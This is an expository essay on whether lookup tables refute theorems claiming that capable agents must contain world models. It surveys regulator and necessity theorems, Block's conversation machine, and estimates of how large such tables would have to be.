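# Lookup tables and memorization as counterexamples to the claim that capable agents need world models

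## Lookup tables, world models and the dispute between them

A lookup table stores a separate answer for each input and shares no computation between inputs except the search for the right row. In the theory of artificial intelligence, it is the standard counterexample to the claim that any agent that performs well must contain a model of its world. Suppose a table lists every situation that a successful agent can meet and the action the agent takes in each. A second agent that only reads actions off this table behaves exactly as the first does, so it performs equally well, but nothing in it predicts what an action will lead to. Good performance alone therefore cannot show that an agent contains a model.

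The objection comes up regularly in work on the agent-like structure problem, the question of when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like machinery inside. The LessWrong post *ruling out lookup tables* states the general fact behind the objection, which is that for any function and any finite set of inputs, some table reproduces the function's behaviour on those inputs.

### Basic terms

An agent is a system that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever those actions affect. The state of the environment is the set of facts at a given moment that determine what can happen next. For a taxi in a street grid, the state might be the current intersection, and an action might be a left turn. A history is the sequence of the agent's observations and actions so far. A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action for each situation, history or goal. Different mechanisms can implement the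 same policy, as a route planner and a printed list of turns can.

Reward is a number that scores how well an agent is doing, and the agent usually aims to collect as much of it as possible over time. Regret is how far an agent's performance falls short of the best achievable. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) normalizes regret as 1 − V/V\*, where V is the agent's probability of success and V\* is the highest probability any policy could reach. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time on a task where 80% is possible has a normalized regret of 0.25.

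Most current agents are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable values called parameters. Gradient descent sets the parameters by repeatedly changing them slightly to reduce the network's errors on a collection of examples called the training data. Experimenters hold back other examples, called test data, to see what the network does with inputs it was not trained on. Generalization is correct performance on such inputs. Memorization is storing information about particular training examples that does not help with any others.

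The term "world model" has no settled meaning. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers have applied it to learned simulators, video generators and systems that predict observations and actions together, and that one can regard even a policy as containing an implicit model. In the narrower sense that matters for the table objection, a world model predicts what the environment will do next, given an action.

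### Why anyone thinks models are necessary

The case for world models starts with flexibility. A driver who makes the same trip every day can follow a fixed list of turns, but one who has to reach any address from any starting point, with roads closing along the way, seems to need something like a map, which can be used to plan routes that nobody has driven yet. The case also rests on hidden information. The 2026 paper *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues that raw observations are not enough for an agent that cannot see the true state, and that it must keep an internal belief about that state and revise it as observations arrive.

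*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) recounts a respectable opposing view. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from a tight loop of perception and action with no internal representation. The later success of "model-free" agents, which learn what to do without a separate component for prediction, gave this view considerable support.

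Older results in control theory do not decide between the two. They show that an agent can behave optimally by tracking beliefs about the state and acting on them. As Nayebi points out, this establishes that a model is sufficient for good behaviour but leaves open whether one is required. Necessity theorems, also known as selection theorems, are meant to answer that question. They assume good performance under stated conditions and derive what must be true of the agent. The good regulator theorem of 1970 was an early attempt.

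Richens and colleagues gave the best-known recent argument that capable agents need world models. Their agent receives a goal along with its history. For every goal up to a certain number of steps, it must succeed with at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability, where δ is a cap on normalized regret. They proved that the policy of any such agent determines an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, which are the chances of each next state given the current state and action. The approximation improves as δ falls or as the goals get longer. They assume nothing about how the agent works inside.

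### Two claims that the word "contain" runs together

A result of this sort can be read as an informational claim or a structural one. The informational claim is that someone who has an agent's policy can work out facts about the environment from it. The structural claim is that the agent has a part that represents the environment and uses this part to choose its actions. The table objection has force only against the structural claim.

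A theorem in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) illustrates the difference. It concerns how much an observer learns about an environment from being told which policy is optimal there. The environment has n states and m actions, and the agent always sees the current state. The observer starts out treating every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. A policy picks one of m actions in each state, so there are mⁿ policies. Harwood and colleagues proved that each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, for any reward that is not the same in every state. In each state where two policies choose different actions, swapping those actions' transition probabilities turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where the other is. Learning which policy is optimal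 therefore cuts the range of possible environments by a factor of mⁿ, a gain of exactly n log m bits.

Put in numbers. With 20 states and 5 actions, the optimal policy carries 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits, of information about the environment. Now write that policy out as a table. It has 20 rows, each row names one of five actions, and naming one of five actions takes about 2.3 bits. The table comes to 46 bits as well. Every bit in it is information about the environment, so the informational claim holds for the table in full. Yet an engineer who opened it would find 20 action names and not one prediction. (The information is also far from complete, since a full description of such an environment takes 1,900 separate probabilities.)

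Harwood and colleagues say explicitly that their result is not a claim about the form of any internal model. Richens and colleagues similarly say that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses one to plan.

Testing the structural claim requires looking inside the system. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose that a neural network contains a world model if its computation passes through an intermediate stage from which a simple function, typically a linear one, can recover a simplified state of the world. They add conditions to exclude trivial cases. For instance, the network has not learned anything by representing the state if the same kind of simple function could recover it from the raw input. Their definition requires only a representation of the current state and leaves the effects of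 actions to later work, so it is weaker than a definition that requires prediction. They still do not count perfect accuracy as enough to meet it. A program could give the next board position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

### Why the mechanism matters when the behaviour is the same

A commenter on *ruling out lookup tables* argued that the distinction between computing a function and storing its table doesn't matter, because for most practical purposes computing a function is just a very good way of compressing its table. The post's author replied with two imaginary systems. AI A learns to compute the best strategy directly, and AI B learns a table of it. They perform equally well on their training inputs, but knowing which is which helps an engineer predict what each will do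 in a different environment, where B's table may have no entry for the inputs it receives.

The commenter has a point when the table covers every input that could occur. In that case no experiment on behaviour could tell the two systems apart, and they differ only in size and internal organization. The mechanism matters when the possible inputs outnumber the tested ones, which is the normal situation for any agent of interest. Performance tests then cover only a sample, and predictions about the rest depend on an account of the mechanism. Li and colleagues make much the same point about disputes over world models, where they say the crucial question is often whether high performance has any chance of extending beyond the current test distribution.

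A network can also behave as if it has an accurate world model when it doesn't. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained networks on sequences of taxi turns in Manhattan. The best network, trained on random walks through the streets, succeeded on 99% of ordinary rides. When the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns with the legal move it ranked lowest, its success rate fell to 51%. The street map they reconstructed from its outputs was a tangle, and they concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the real one.

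Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the network trained on random walks and found a faithful map in it. From that activity, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy on held-out rides. When they altered the network's internal record of its position, its next turn changed as if the taxi had moved, which is evidence that the network uses the map. They traced the failures to interference between overlapping representations of different intersections, which grew worse on long rides of a kind that training almost never included. How well a system behaves therefore doesn't settle whether it has a world model, since the tic-tac-toe table behaves perfectly without one and this network can fail badly with a good one.

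### The running example: addition modulo 113

A real agent's lookup table would be too large to write out, so it helps to study a task with few enough inputs to count. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small neural networks on addition modulo 113. The input is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 112, and the answer is the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37. One can treat this task as a miniature world in which the first number is a position on a ring of 113 places, the second is an action that moves that many places forward, and the answer is the next position.

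There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Each answer is one of 113 numbers and takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits, to store. If the rows stand in a fixed order, so that the inputs themselves need no storage, the complete table takes about 87,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes. The rule fits in one line of code:

(a + b) % 113

The rule is 13 characters long, or 104 bits at 8 bits per character, not counting the software that runs it. The table is more than 800 times as long. With a modulus of 1,009, the table would grow to about ten million bits, while the rule would grow by one character.

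The table and the rule give the same answers on the full set of pairs, so an outside observer can distinguish them only when some pairs are missing from the table. Nanda and colleagues trained networks on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and tested them on the rest. A table of the training pairs has no row for the other 8,900 or so, where a random guess is right once in 113 times, while the rule gives the correct answer for all of them. They trained the networks by gradient descent with weight decay (a penalty that steadily shrinks the parameters). The networks at first fitted the training pairs while failing on the rest, and much later reached nearly perfect test accuracy, a delayed jump known as grokking.

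The example isolates the difference between storing answers and computing them. It is limited because it has no reward, hidden state or long history, and because the task is itself to predict the next position, so the complete table predicts this small world perfectly.

### Three questions for the evidence

A lookup table for addition modulo 113 is possible, since it can be written out in full. Whether one is possible for an agent under the conditions of a necessity theorem depends on what the theorem requires and on whether a table of the agent's actions meets that requirement.

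A lookup table that is possible in principle may be far too large for the system in question to store. The usual way to exclude tables is to cap description length, the number of bits needed to write the system down in a fixed language. A cap of 10,000 bits would exclude the 87,000-bit table but allow the one-line rule.

A network with ample room for a table may still not learn one, because gradient descent reaches some parameter settings far more readily than others. It may also learn a table when it could have learned a rule. Whether training produces a table is a question about training methods and data, and experiments bear on it more directly than proofs do.

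A firm "no" to one of these questions would not show that the system has a world model. As *ruling out lookup tables* acknowledges, a program too short to be a table of the tested answers must be doing something else, but it need not be computing the intended function. Many programs also combine lookup with other computation. For example, a program can find the square of a number's last digit by computing the remainder on division by ten and then looking up the square in a ten-row table. This program handles every whole number correctly, even though part of it is a table.

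## Proofs that capable agents must have models, and whether a table satisfies them

A theorem that capable agents must have models applies to everything that meets its assumptions. If a lookup table can meet them, "model" in the theorem must mean something that a table can have. One can therefore test each theorem by constructing a table that performs as well as the theorem requires and checking what counts as the table's model.

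### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, wanted to show that anything controlling a complex system has to model it, and they expected the result to apply to brains as well as machines. They considered a system whose state varies, a regulator that chooses an action, and an outcome that depends on both. They called a regulator optimal if the outcomes had the lowest possible entropy. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are and is zero if the outcome is always the same.

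Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator picks its action as a function of the system's state. Suppose that in one state of the system, a regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. It could make its outcomes less spread out by choosing the action with the more common outcome more often, so it is not optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one without doing any worse.

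This leaves one action for each state, which is a lookup table. The table satisfies the theorem, because by a model Conant and Ashby meant only a function from states to actions. Even a constant action can qualify. Suppose closing a valve keeps the pressure in a pipe at zero, whatever the pressure upstream. A regulator that always closes the valve is optimal, and it counts as a model of the upstream pressure even though it never responds to it. Richens and colleagues make the same criticism, and they don't accept such a fixed rule as meaningful evidence of a model.

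Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, but called these unnecessarily complex. However, the only complexity their proof removes is pointless randomness, such as tossing a coin between two actions with the same result. By this standard, adding rows to a table does not make it more complex.

### A memory for decisions not yet known

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, proposed two repairs. The original proof gives the regulator direct access to the system's state, so it doesn't have to infer the state. In the first repair, the regulator receives only data about the state. An optimal regulator with no needless variation then behaves like one that computes the probability of each state from the data and chooses its action from those probabilities alone. As Wentworth points out, this is only an equivalence of behaviour, and a table that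 maps data to actions can behave the same way.

The second repair does constrain what happens inside the agent. As an illustration, an engineer on the night shift reads the instruments in a power plant, leaves a note and goes home. In the morning, a colleague learns which of many possible decisions the plant needs and must make it using only the note. Wentworth assumes that the morning decisions are optimal and that the note holds as little information as possible. The possible decisions must also be varied enough that, whenever two sets of readings imply different probabilities for the state of the plant, at least one decision has a different best answer.

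Under these conditions, the notes match the probabilities one to one. Two sets of readings that imply the same probabilities have the same best answer to every decision, so they get the same minimal note. If the probabilities differ, some decision requires different answers, so the notes must differ.

Both engineers can be replaced with tables. Suppose the readings can imply only a 10%, 40% or 80% chance that the main pump will fail. The first table lists a note ("1", "2" or "3") for each set of readings. The second table lists an answer for each pair of note and decision. This pair of tables meets all the conditions, and the conclusion is true of it.

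The conclusion improves on the original theorem because it identifies a part of the system that carries information about the world and that the actions depend on. It does not establish how the system uses that information. Wentworth notes that the information can be encoded in any way, so nothing in the tables has to calculate with a probability. The limit on information also applies only to the note, so the tables on either side of it can be any size. Any prediction of an action's consequences would belong in the second stage, whose mechanism the theorem does not constrain.

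### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues aim to recover the transition probabilities themselves, which is more demanding. Their environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities never change. The agent sees the state, and the history and goal together determine its action.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each requiring certain states or actions to occur now, at the next step or eventually. A goal's depth is its number of sub-goals. The agent's normalized regret is at most δ for every goal of depth up to n.

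Goals can also offer alternatives, so that we can learn something from which one the agent chooses. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If the robot is competent, its choice shows which option is more likely to work.

The proof uses such choices to measure probabilities. Suppose pushing a stiff door takes the agent into the next room with unknown probability P. The goal is to push the door 50 times, returning to it after each attempt, and get through either at most k times or more than k times. The agent must commit to one alternative with its first action, say by moving left for "at most k" or right for "more than k". Later actions can't improve the odds, because each attempt succeeds with probability P and there is no deadline for returning to the door. An optimal agent's first action therefore shows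 which alternative is more likely.

An investigator repeats the question for every k from 0 upwards and notes where the agent switches from right to left. If P is 0.5, the best choices around the switch are these:

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 34% | 66% | Right |
| 24 | 44% | 56% | Right |
| 25 | 56% | 44% | Left |
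| 26 | 66% | 34% | Left |

The switch comes at 25, and 25/50 gives the estimate 0.5.

Each attempt takes two sub-goals and the opening action takes one more, so 50 attempts make a goal of depth 101. Richens and colleagues proved that for goals of depth n the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5 and n = 101, an optimal agent (δ = 0) gives an error of at most √(0.5/100), or about 0.07. If the agent only has to reach half the best achievable success rate (δ = 0.5), the bound rises to √(0.5/50), or 0.10.

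The table shows why even such a poor agent reveals so much. With δ = 0.5, the agent can choose the worse alternative only if its chance of success is at least half that of the better one. At k = 23 the agent can still do so, since 34% is slightly more than half of 66%. At k = 22 the chances are 24% and 76%, so the agent has to go right. By symmetry, it has to go left from k = 27 onwards. The switch must therefore fall between 23 and 27, which puts the estimate between 0.46 and 0.54. The general bound is looser because it has to cover every value of P and δ.

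Estimates improve with longer goals. At depth 1,001, the error is at most 0.07 even for an agent with δ = 0.9. Rare transitions are harder to recover. For a transition with P = 0.01 and goals of depth 101, the error bound for an optimal agent is 0.014. This is larger than the probability itself, so an agent could perform well without distinguishing the transition from an impossible one.

The requirement doesn't apply to agents that are optimal only for goals they must reach at the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's policy doesn't narrow the possible values of any transition probability beyond the full range of 0 to 1. To act well one step ahead, an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%.

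### What a table of histories and goals contains

Richens and colleagues define an agent as a function from histories and goals to actions, so a table listing an optimal agent's action for every history and goal is also an agent. (Histories have no maximum length here, so the full table would be infinite. The theorem allows this, and size is a separate question.) The table has zero regret. An investigator who queries it about the door gets the same responses as from the original agent and arrives at the same estimate of P. The theorem therefore applies fully to the table, which "contains" a model as accurate as any agent's.

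In the table's column for the door, the entries are "right" up to k = 24 and "left" after that. No row contains the number 0.5. Working it out requires comparing many rows to find where the entries change, then dividing by 50. The table never does this, since it only looks up one row for each goal and returns one action. The informational claim is therefore true of the table, but the structural claim is false.

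Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent plans, and they draw no conclusion about what it knows. They say that they aim to recover the environment's true dynamics, not the model the agent uses to choose its actions. They can also recover the agent's own model, but that result assumes rather than proves that the agent has one, and it assumes that the agent acts almost consistently with it.

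Some of their other statements can be read as making a stronger claim. For example, they write that nobody can train an agent to generalize to long tasks without its learning a world model. This is right about the information required, because the process that fills in the table has to get the correct entries from somewhere, whether from experience or from a designer. But this doesn't imply that the process produces a component that predicts.

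They also argue that any sufficiently capable network must have a world model in its activations (the values it computes while running), since these determine its policy. That is true of the activations across all goals taken together. But the table uses only one row to handle a single goal, and the row for k = 24 gives just one comparison between two chances. The theorem doesn't require the value of P to be present inside the agent at any one moment.

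### Average performance, random choices and hidden states

Real agents fail badly at some goals, often choose at random and rarely see the whole state of their environment. Richens and colleagues studied the first problem by training agents on records of random behaviour in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. A simplified version of the extraction procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. The experiment shows that the extraction procedure is robust to such failures, but it didn't test how the agents produced their actions.

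Nayebi proved a version of the theorem that requires only low average regret and allows the agent to choose randomly. The argument starts with a choice between two opposite bets. If the better bet wins 75% of the time and the agent picks the worse one with probability w, the agent's normalized regret is two thirds of w. An average regret of 1% on such bets therefore means the agent picks the wrong side at most 1.5% of the time. Low regret shows less about the agent's choices when the bets are close to even, because mistakes on those bets add little regret.

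For hidden states, Nayebi uses bets about what the agent will observe after a given series of actions. Simple yes-or-no bets don't reveal the probabilities, because the best bet is the same whether an event has a 60% or a 90% chance. Nayebi proved that two different environments can have exactly the same best yes-or-no bets. To recover the probabilities, an investigator has to offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and vary that chance. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an agent that has no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05.

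Nayebi also has a theorem about memory, which comes closer to a claim about the inside of the agent. If an agent's memory is the same after two histories that clearly call for opposite bets, the agent must lose on at least one of them. Low regret requires a memory that keeps such histories apart. A table with one row per history meets this requirement because it never merges any two. Nayebi also proved that the memories of any two successful agents must match up to a relabelling, under the further assumption that memory makes no distinctions beyond those the bets require. As with the engineer's notes, the labels could still be row numbers in another table.

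*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to random choices and hidden states, but still requires the agent to do well on every goal. With random choices, δ must be below 0.5, because an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between "at most k" and "more than k" succeeds half the time whatever P is. That agent satisfies δ = 0.5, but its choices reveal nothing about P. The bound of 0.10 in the earlier example therefore holds only for deterministic agents. For optimal agents that may randomize, the bound for 50 attempts and P = 0.5 is 0.11 instead of 0.07.

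The result for hidden states is stranger because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states, which the agent may reach without noticing, and that there is no deadline. After the first action, wandering at random is optimal because it eventually produces the required number of attempts, so the agent needs knowledge only to choose the first action. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing anything about that world. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking longer might make the theorem false.

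This proof makes the table easy to construct. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 1,900 transition probabilities, and measuring each one with 50 attempts takes 50 informative values of k. A list of the best first action for every case therefore has 95,000 one-bit entries, or about 12 kilobytes. An agent that looks up its first action in this list and then moves at random is optimal for every goal used in the measurement. Storing the probabilities themselves to the same precision would take about 10,800 bits, a ninth as much, but the list is still small enough for any modern computer to store easily.

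The theorem as Richens and colleagues state it covers far more goals than this, and the number grows doubly exponentially with depth. They note that their proof uses only a small subset of these goals. Cifuentes showed that goals with just two alternatives, such as "get through the door five times in a row or fail 20 times in a row", are enough, which reduces the growth to a single exponential. Reaching the same conclusion from fewer demands on the agent makes the theorem stronger, but it also means that a smaller table can meet those demands.

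Goyal and Yadav (2026), in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, take another approach to hidden states in POMDPs, which are environments that an agent can observe only in part. They assume that the environment restarts from time to time, which makes it possible to recreate the same history and query the agent repeatedly from that point. They conclude that an agent optimal for a rich enough class of goals must implicitly encode a predictive model of its observations. Recreating the agent's situation only approximately adds a small, bounded error and greatly reduces the number of samples needed. Someone could restart and query a table in the same way, so this conclusion is also informational.

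### Tables in worlds drawn at random

Harwood and colleagues found that an optimal policy for an environment with n states and m actions contains n log m bits. A table of that policy is the same length, so this result is not grounds for ruling out tables by their size.

*How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?*, an informal account of the result, explains where the number comes from. In almost every possible environment, one wrong action in one state makes a policy suboptimal. Each state therefore requires its own choice among m actions, which takes log m bits.

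If every set of transition probabilities is equally likely, so is every policy, and most policies then have no description much shorter than their table. For example, with 20 states and 5 actions there are 5²⁰ policies, or about 2⁴⁶, but fewer than 2³⁷ descriptions of 36 bits or less, so fewer than one policy in 500 can have a description at least ten bits shorter than its table.

Even at one bit for each of the 1,900 probabilities, a full world model would take about 40 times as much space as the 46-bit table. An agent with a single fixed reward and little memory would do better to store the table, so pressure to be small would favor the table over a world model here.

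This argument depends on the world having no regularities. Harwood and colleagues showed that their result also holds when some environments are more likely than others, provided that relabelling the actions doesn't change an environment's probability. Most environments of interest don't meet this condition. In a street grid, a left turn has the same kind of effect at every intersection, so swapping left and right at one intersection would produce a much less likely world. A policy for a regular world can be far shorter than its table, just as the rule for addition modulo 113 is far shorter than the full addition table. An argument from size therefore requires an assumption about the world as well as a limit on the agent.

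The figure of n log m bits holds even for a reward that counts only the next step, provided that the agent might start in any state. This is compatible with the proof by Richens and colleagues that the policy of an agent optimal for immediate goals puts no bound on any single transition probability. Knowing which action is best rules out many combinations of probabilities, but each individual probability can still take any value.

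### Definitions that almost anything satisfies

A separate objection from the one about tables is that some of these theorems define "model" so loosely that their conclusions are trivial. Under the original good regulator theorem, the regulator that always closes the valve counts as a model, and so does Wentworth's example of a regulator that receives the state of a complex system and outputs it unchanged.

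Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, respond by redefining a model as beliefs that an observer attributes to the agent. Some combined states of the agent and its environment count as good, and the agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good combined states that the pair never leaves once inside. The observer can then interpret each internal state of the agent as the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in this set.

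A thermostat might keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. If the heater is on only when the room is below 22, an observer can read "on" as the belief that the room is between 19 and 22. Virgo and colleagues proved that beliefs attributed this way always change consistently. After each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every state of the environment that someone reasoning correctly from the old belief would still consider possible. It may also include other states, because Virgo and colleagues allow the agent to forget.

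Virgo and colleagues' theorem applies to anything that regulates successfully, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state and no sensors, so the belief an observer attributes to it never changes. They accept this and call the doorstop's model trivial. A table that keeps track of its current row and regulates successfully also has a model in this sense. Virgo and colleagues don't draw Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers have to begin by building a model.

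A critic can reply that a definition broad enough to include doorstops makes the theorem true but uninteresting. Virgo and colleagues have a reasonable answer: they treat a model as part of a way of interpreting the system, not as a property of the system alone, and some interpretations are far richer than others. This also lets them account for simple robots that do their job with no apparent model. But with this answer they give up the structural claim, because the same mechanism can support several interpretations.

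Richens and colleagues can answer the charge of triviality differently, because their performance requirement excludes the trivial cases. An agent that always chose "at most k" would fail almost every time at k = 0, where it would have to fail to open the door in all 50 attempts. Nayebi excludes constant policies similarly, by requiring that each side of the bet be clearly right in a minimum share of cases. These requirements exclude the doorstop and the valve, but not the table of histories and goals, which has all the information the theorems require and lacks only a mechanism that predicts.

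## How large a table would have to be

The necessity theorems cannot rule out a lookup table, because a table can meet their conditions, but the size of the table might rule it out. The argument about size began in the philosophy of mind with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to work out which is which.

### Block's conversation machine

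In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes an hour-long Turing test by lookup. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A huge team of programmers lists every conversation in which one side's contributions are all sensible, and records the list on tape. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

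Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. The machine has this capacity, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", since a programmer had come up with every clever reply in advance. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. The lookup-table objection to the claim that capable agents need world models has the same form.

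Block started from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences, supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour-long conversation. This gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. He also described a smaller table that stores only one reply to each remark, so the possibilities multiply only when the judge speaks. If the judge makes 50 remarks, the number falls to about 10⁷⁵⁰, still far more than the number of particles in the universe.

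He didn't think this mattered, because a definition of intelligence has to hold in every logically possible case, so a machine that nobody could build is still a counterexample. This argument works well against a definition, and equally well against anyone who reads a necessity theorem as a proof of the structural claim. It helps much less in deciding whether a particular robot or neural network could be a lookup table.

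### Replies that deny the table is possible

Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, replaced conversation with addition, a task that everyone understands. A person who cannot add sits in a room and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A gives the sum of every possible list, so the person only has to find the right page. There are 10²⁰⁰ such lists. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at 10¹⁰⁰, a generous estimate, so each atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ sums. A partial table of 10²⁰ sums, which Levesque considered the limit of what engineers could build, would have a 10⁻¹⁸⁰ chance of covering a randomly chosen list.

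Book B has only a few pages. It contains a table of single-digit sums and instructions for working through the columns and carrying digits. Levesque also describes two books in between, with larger tables and fewer steps:

| Book | What its table covers | Rows | Lookups per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Whole lists | 10²⁰⁰ | 1 |
| C | Pairs of ten-digit numbers | 10²⁰ | 20, plus carrying |
| D | Pairs of two-digit numbers | 10,000 | 300 |
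| B | Pairs of digits | 100 | 600 |

Levesque counts Books B, C and D as methods of addition, even though all three contain tables, because each could easily be extended to longer lists.

Levesque also makes a stronger claim, that a reader would learn to add from any book small enough to exist. He argues that once the full table is too large, the only alternative is to split the numbers up, work on the pieces and combine the results, which anyone would call addition. This is plausible for addition, where the known short methods resemble one another. Levesque extends the claim to conversation because he thinks conversation is even harder to fake. But this assumes that the short methods for a complicated task also resemble one another, which is in dispute for agents.

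Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated the longest test that a table could pass. At 200 words a minute and about 5 bits of information per word, speech carries about 16.7 bits a second, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. Shieber allowed one bit of storage per conversation and assumed an impossibly good memory, with one bit in every cube as wide as the Planck length (about 10⁻³⁵ metres), filling a sphere nearly 14 billion light years across. This memory could hold a table for a conversation of 37 seconds. Making the sphere ten times as wide would add 0.6 seconds.

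The machine must also fetch its answers before the test ends, and no signal travels faster than light. This reduces the limit on the test's length to 27 seconds, regardless of the size of the universe. A memory with a radius of one mile and a more realistic density of one terabit per cubic centimetre would hold enough for a test of 5.6 seconds.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson similarly argued in 2011 that the difference between a table that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation and a program that does not is philosophically important in itself.

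### Replies that relocate the intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, asked where the table's entries come from. His essay *Artificial Addition* describes a world where nobody understands arithmetic, and pocket calculators store a giant table of sums that people typed in by hand. Such a calculator gives correct sums only because something else worked them out first. Yudkowsky has also argued that the entries in a table that imitates a whole person are too well chosen to be an accident, so whatever filled in the table had to do the thinking.

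Block would agree, since he credits the machine's intelligence to its programmers. The reply therefore explains the table's success without showing that the table itself is intelligent. Applied to world models, it supports only the claim that a model probably existed somewhere in the process that produced the table.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that the intelligence could be in the table, though he accepts that the table would be absurdly large. Even when he restricts the judge to short remarks made mostly of common words, he counts about 3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks at each turn and more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible conversations over fifty turns. He is still willing to imagine such a table, and asks how it could come about without a team of people acting out every conversation.

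McDermott's answer starts from an ordinary program that simulates a person well enough to pass the test. The program runs in a loop: it reads a remark, updates its memory and replies. Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, sometimes speed up a loop by writing out its repetitions one after another. Since the test lasts an hour, the number of repetitions is limited, and writing out every repetition for every possible remark would in principle produce a gigantic tree of stored replies. Each step in the conversion is mechanical and leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, and McDermott sees none at which an intelligent program would stop being intelligent.

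Many small changes can still add up to a large one. In the original program, every conversation uses the same code for doing arithmetic or anticipating the judge's reaction. The conversion gives each branch its own copy of that code and then replaces the copy with its result, so the branches end up sharing no computation. Whether the finished table thinks is debatable, but it no longer has a part that makes predictions. McDermott's argument therefore defends the table's intelligence better than it defends the structural claim.

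### Counting an agent's histories

An agent's table grows in the same way as a table of conversations. If an agent receives one of two possible observations at each step, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible histories after 100 steps. The rows don't need to record the agent's past actions, because a fixed policy without randomness determines them from the observations. If each row held a single bit, the table would fill almost 1,300 cubic kilometres at Shieber's density of one terabit per cubic centimetre. Including rows for the shorter histories would roughly double that volume. With 256 possible observations at each step, there would be about 7 × 10²⁴⁰ histories after 100 steps.

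However, the table needs rows only for histories that can occur. In a deterministic world with one starting point, a fixed policy always produces the same history. The agent can ignore its observations and follow a single list of 100 actions, which takes 100 bits if there are two possible actions at each step. Similarly, a recorded series of button presses can win a video game that always starts identically and has no random events. The game's complexity doesn't make the list any longer.

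Most environments fall between these extremes. Suppose that at each step there is a 1% chance of a surprise, such as a blocked road, and that everything else is predictable. There are still 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns of surprises over 100 steps, but 98% of runs contain three surprises or fewer, and there are only 166,751 such patterns. A table of these patterns, with 100 actions for each, would have fewer than 17 million entries and could easily fit on a phone. It would act perfectly in 98% of runs, even if it failed completely in the rest.

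The size of the table depends on how unpredictable the agent's observations are and how often the agent is allowed to fail. A table can much more easily perform well on average than in every case. Additional starting points and goals make the table larger, because each combination may need its own list of actions even in a deterministic world.

### A minimum length for tables

In *ruling out lookup tables*, Alfred Harwood derived a lower bound on the length of a lookup table, so testing a program of known length can show that it isn't one. He counts a program as a lookup table if it stores some representation of every input and output and searches through them for the answer. The program may compress the entries by replacing them with short codewords.

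A table of N input-output pairs has 2N entries. The program must be able to tell where one codeword ends and the next begins, and this limits how many codewords can be short. The Kraft inequality (also called the Kraft–McMillan inequality) states the limit precisely. If the distinct entries have codewords of lengths L₁, L₂ and so on, then

2^(−L₁) + 2^(−L₂) + … ≤ 1

A one-bit codeword uses up half of the available code space, a two-bit codeword a quarter, and a three-bit codeword an eighth, so making some codewords shorter forces others to be longer.

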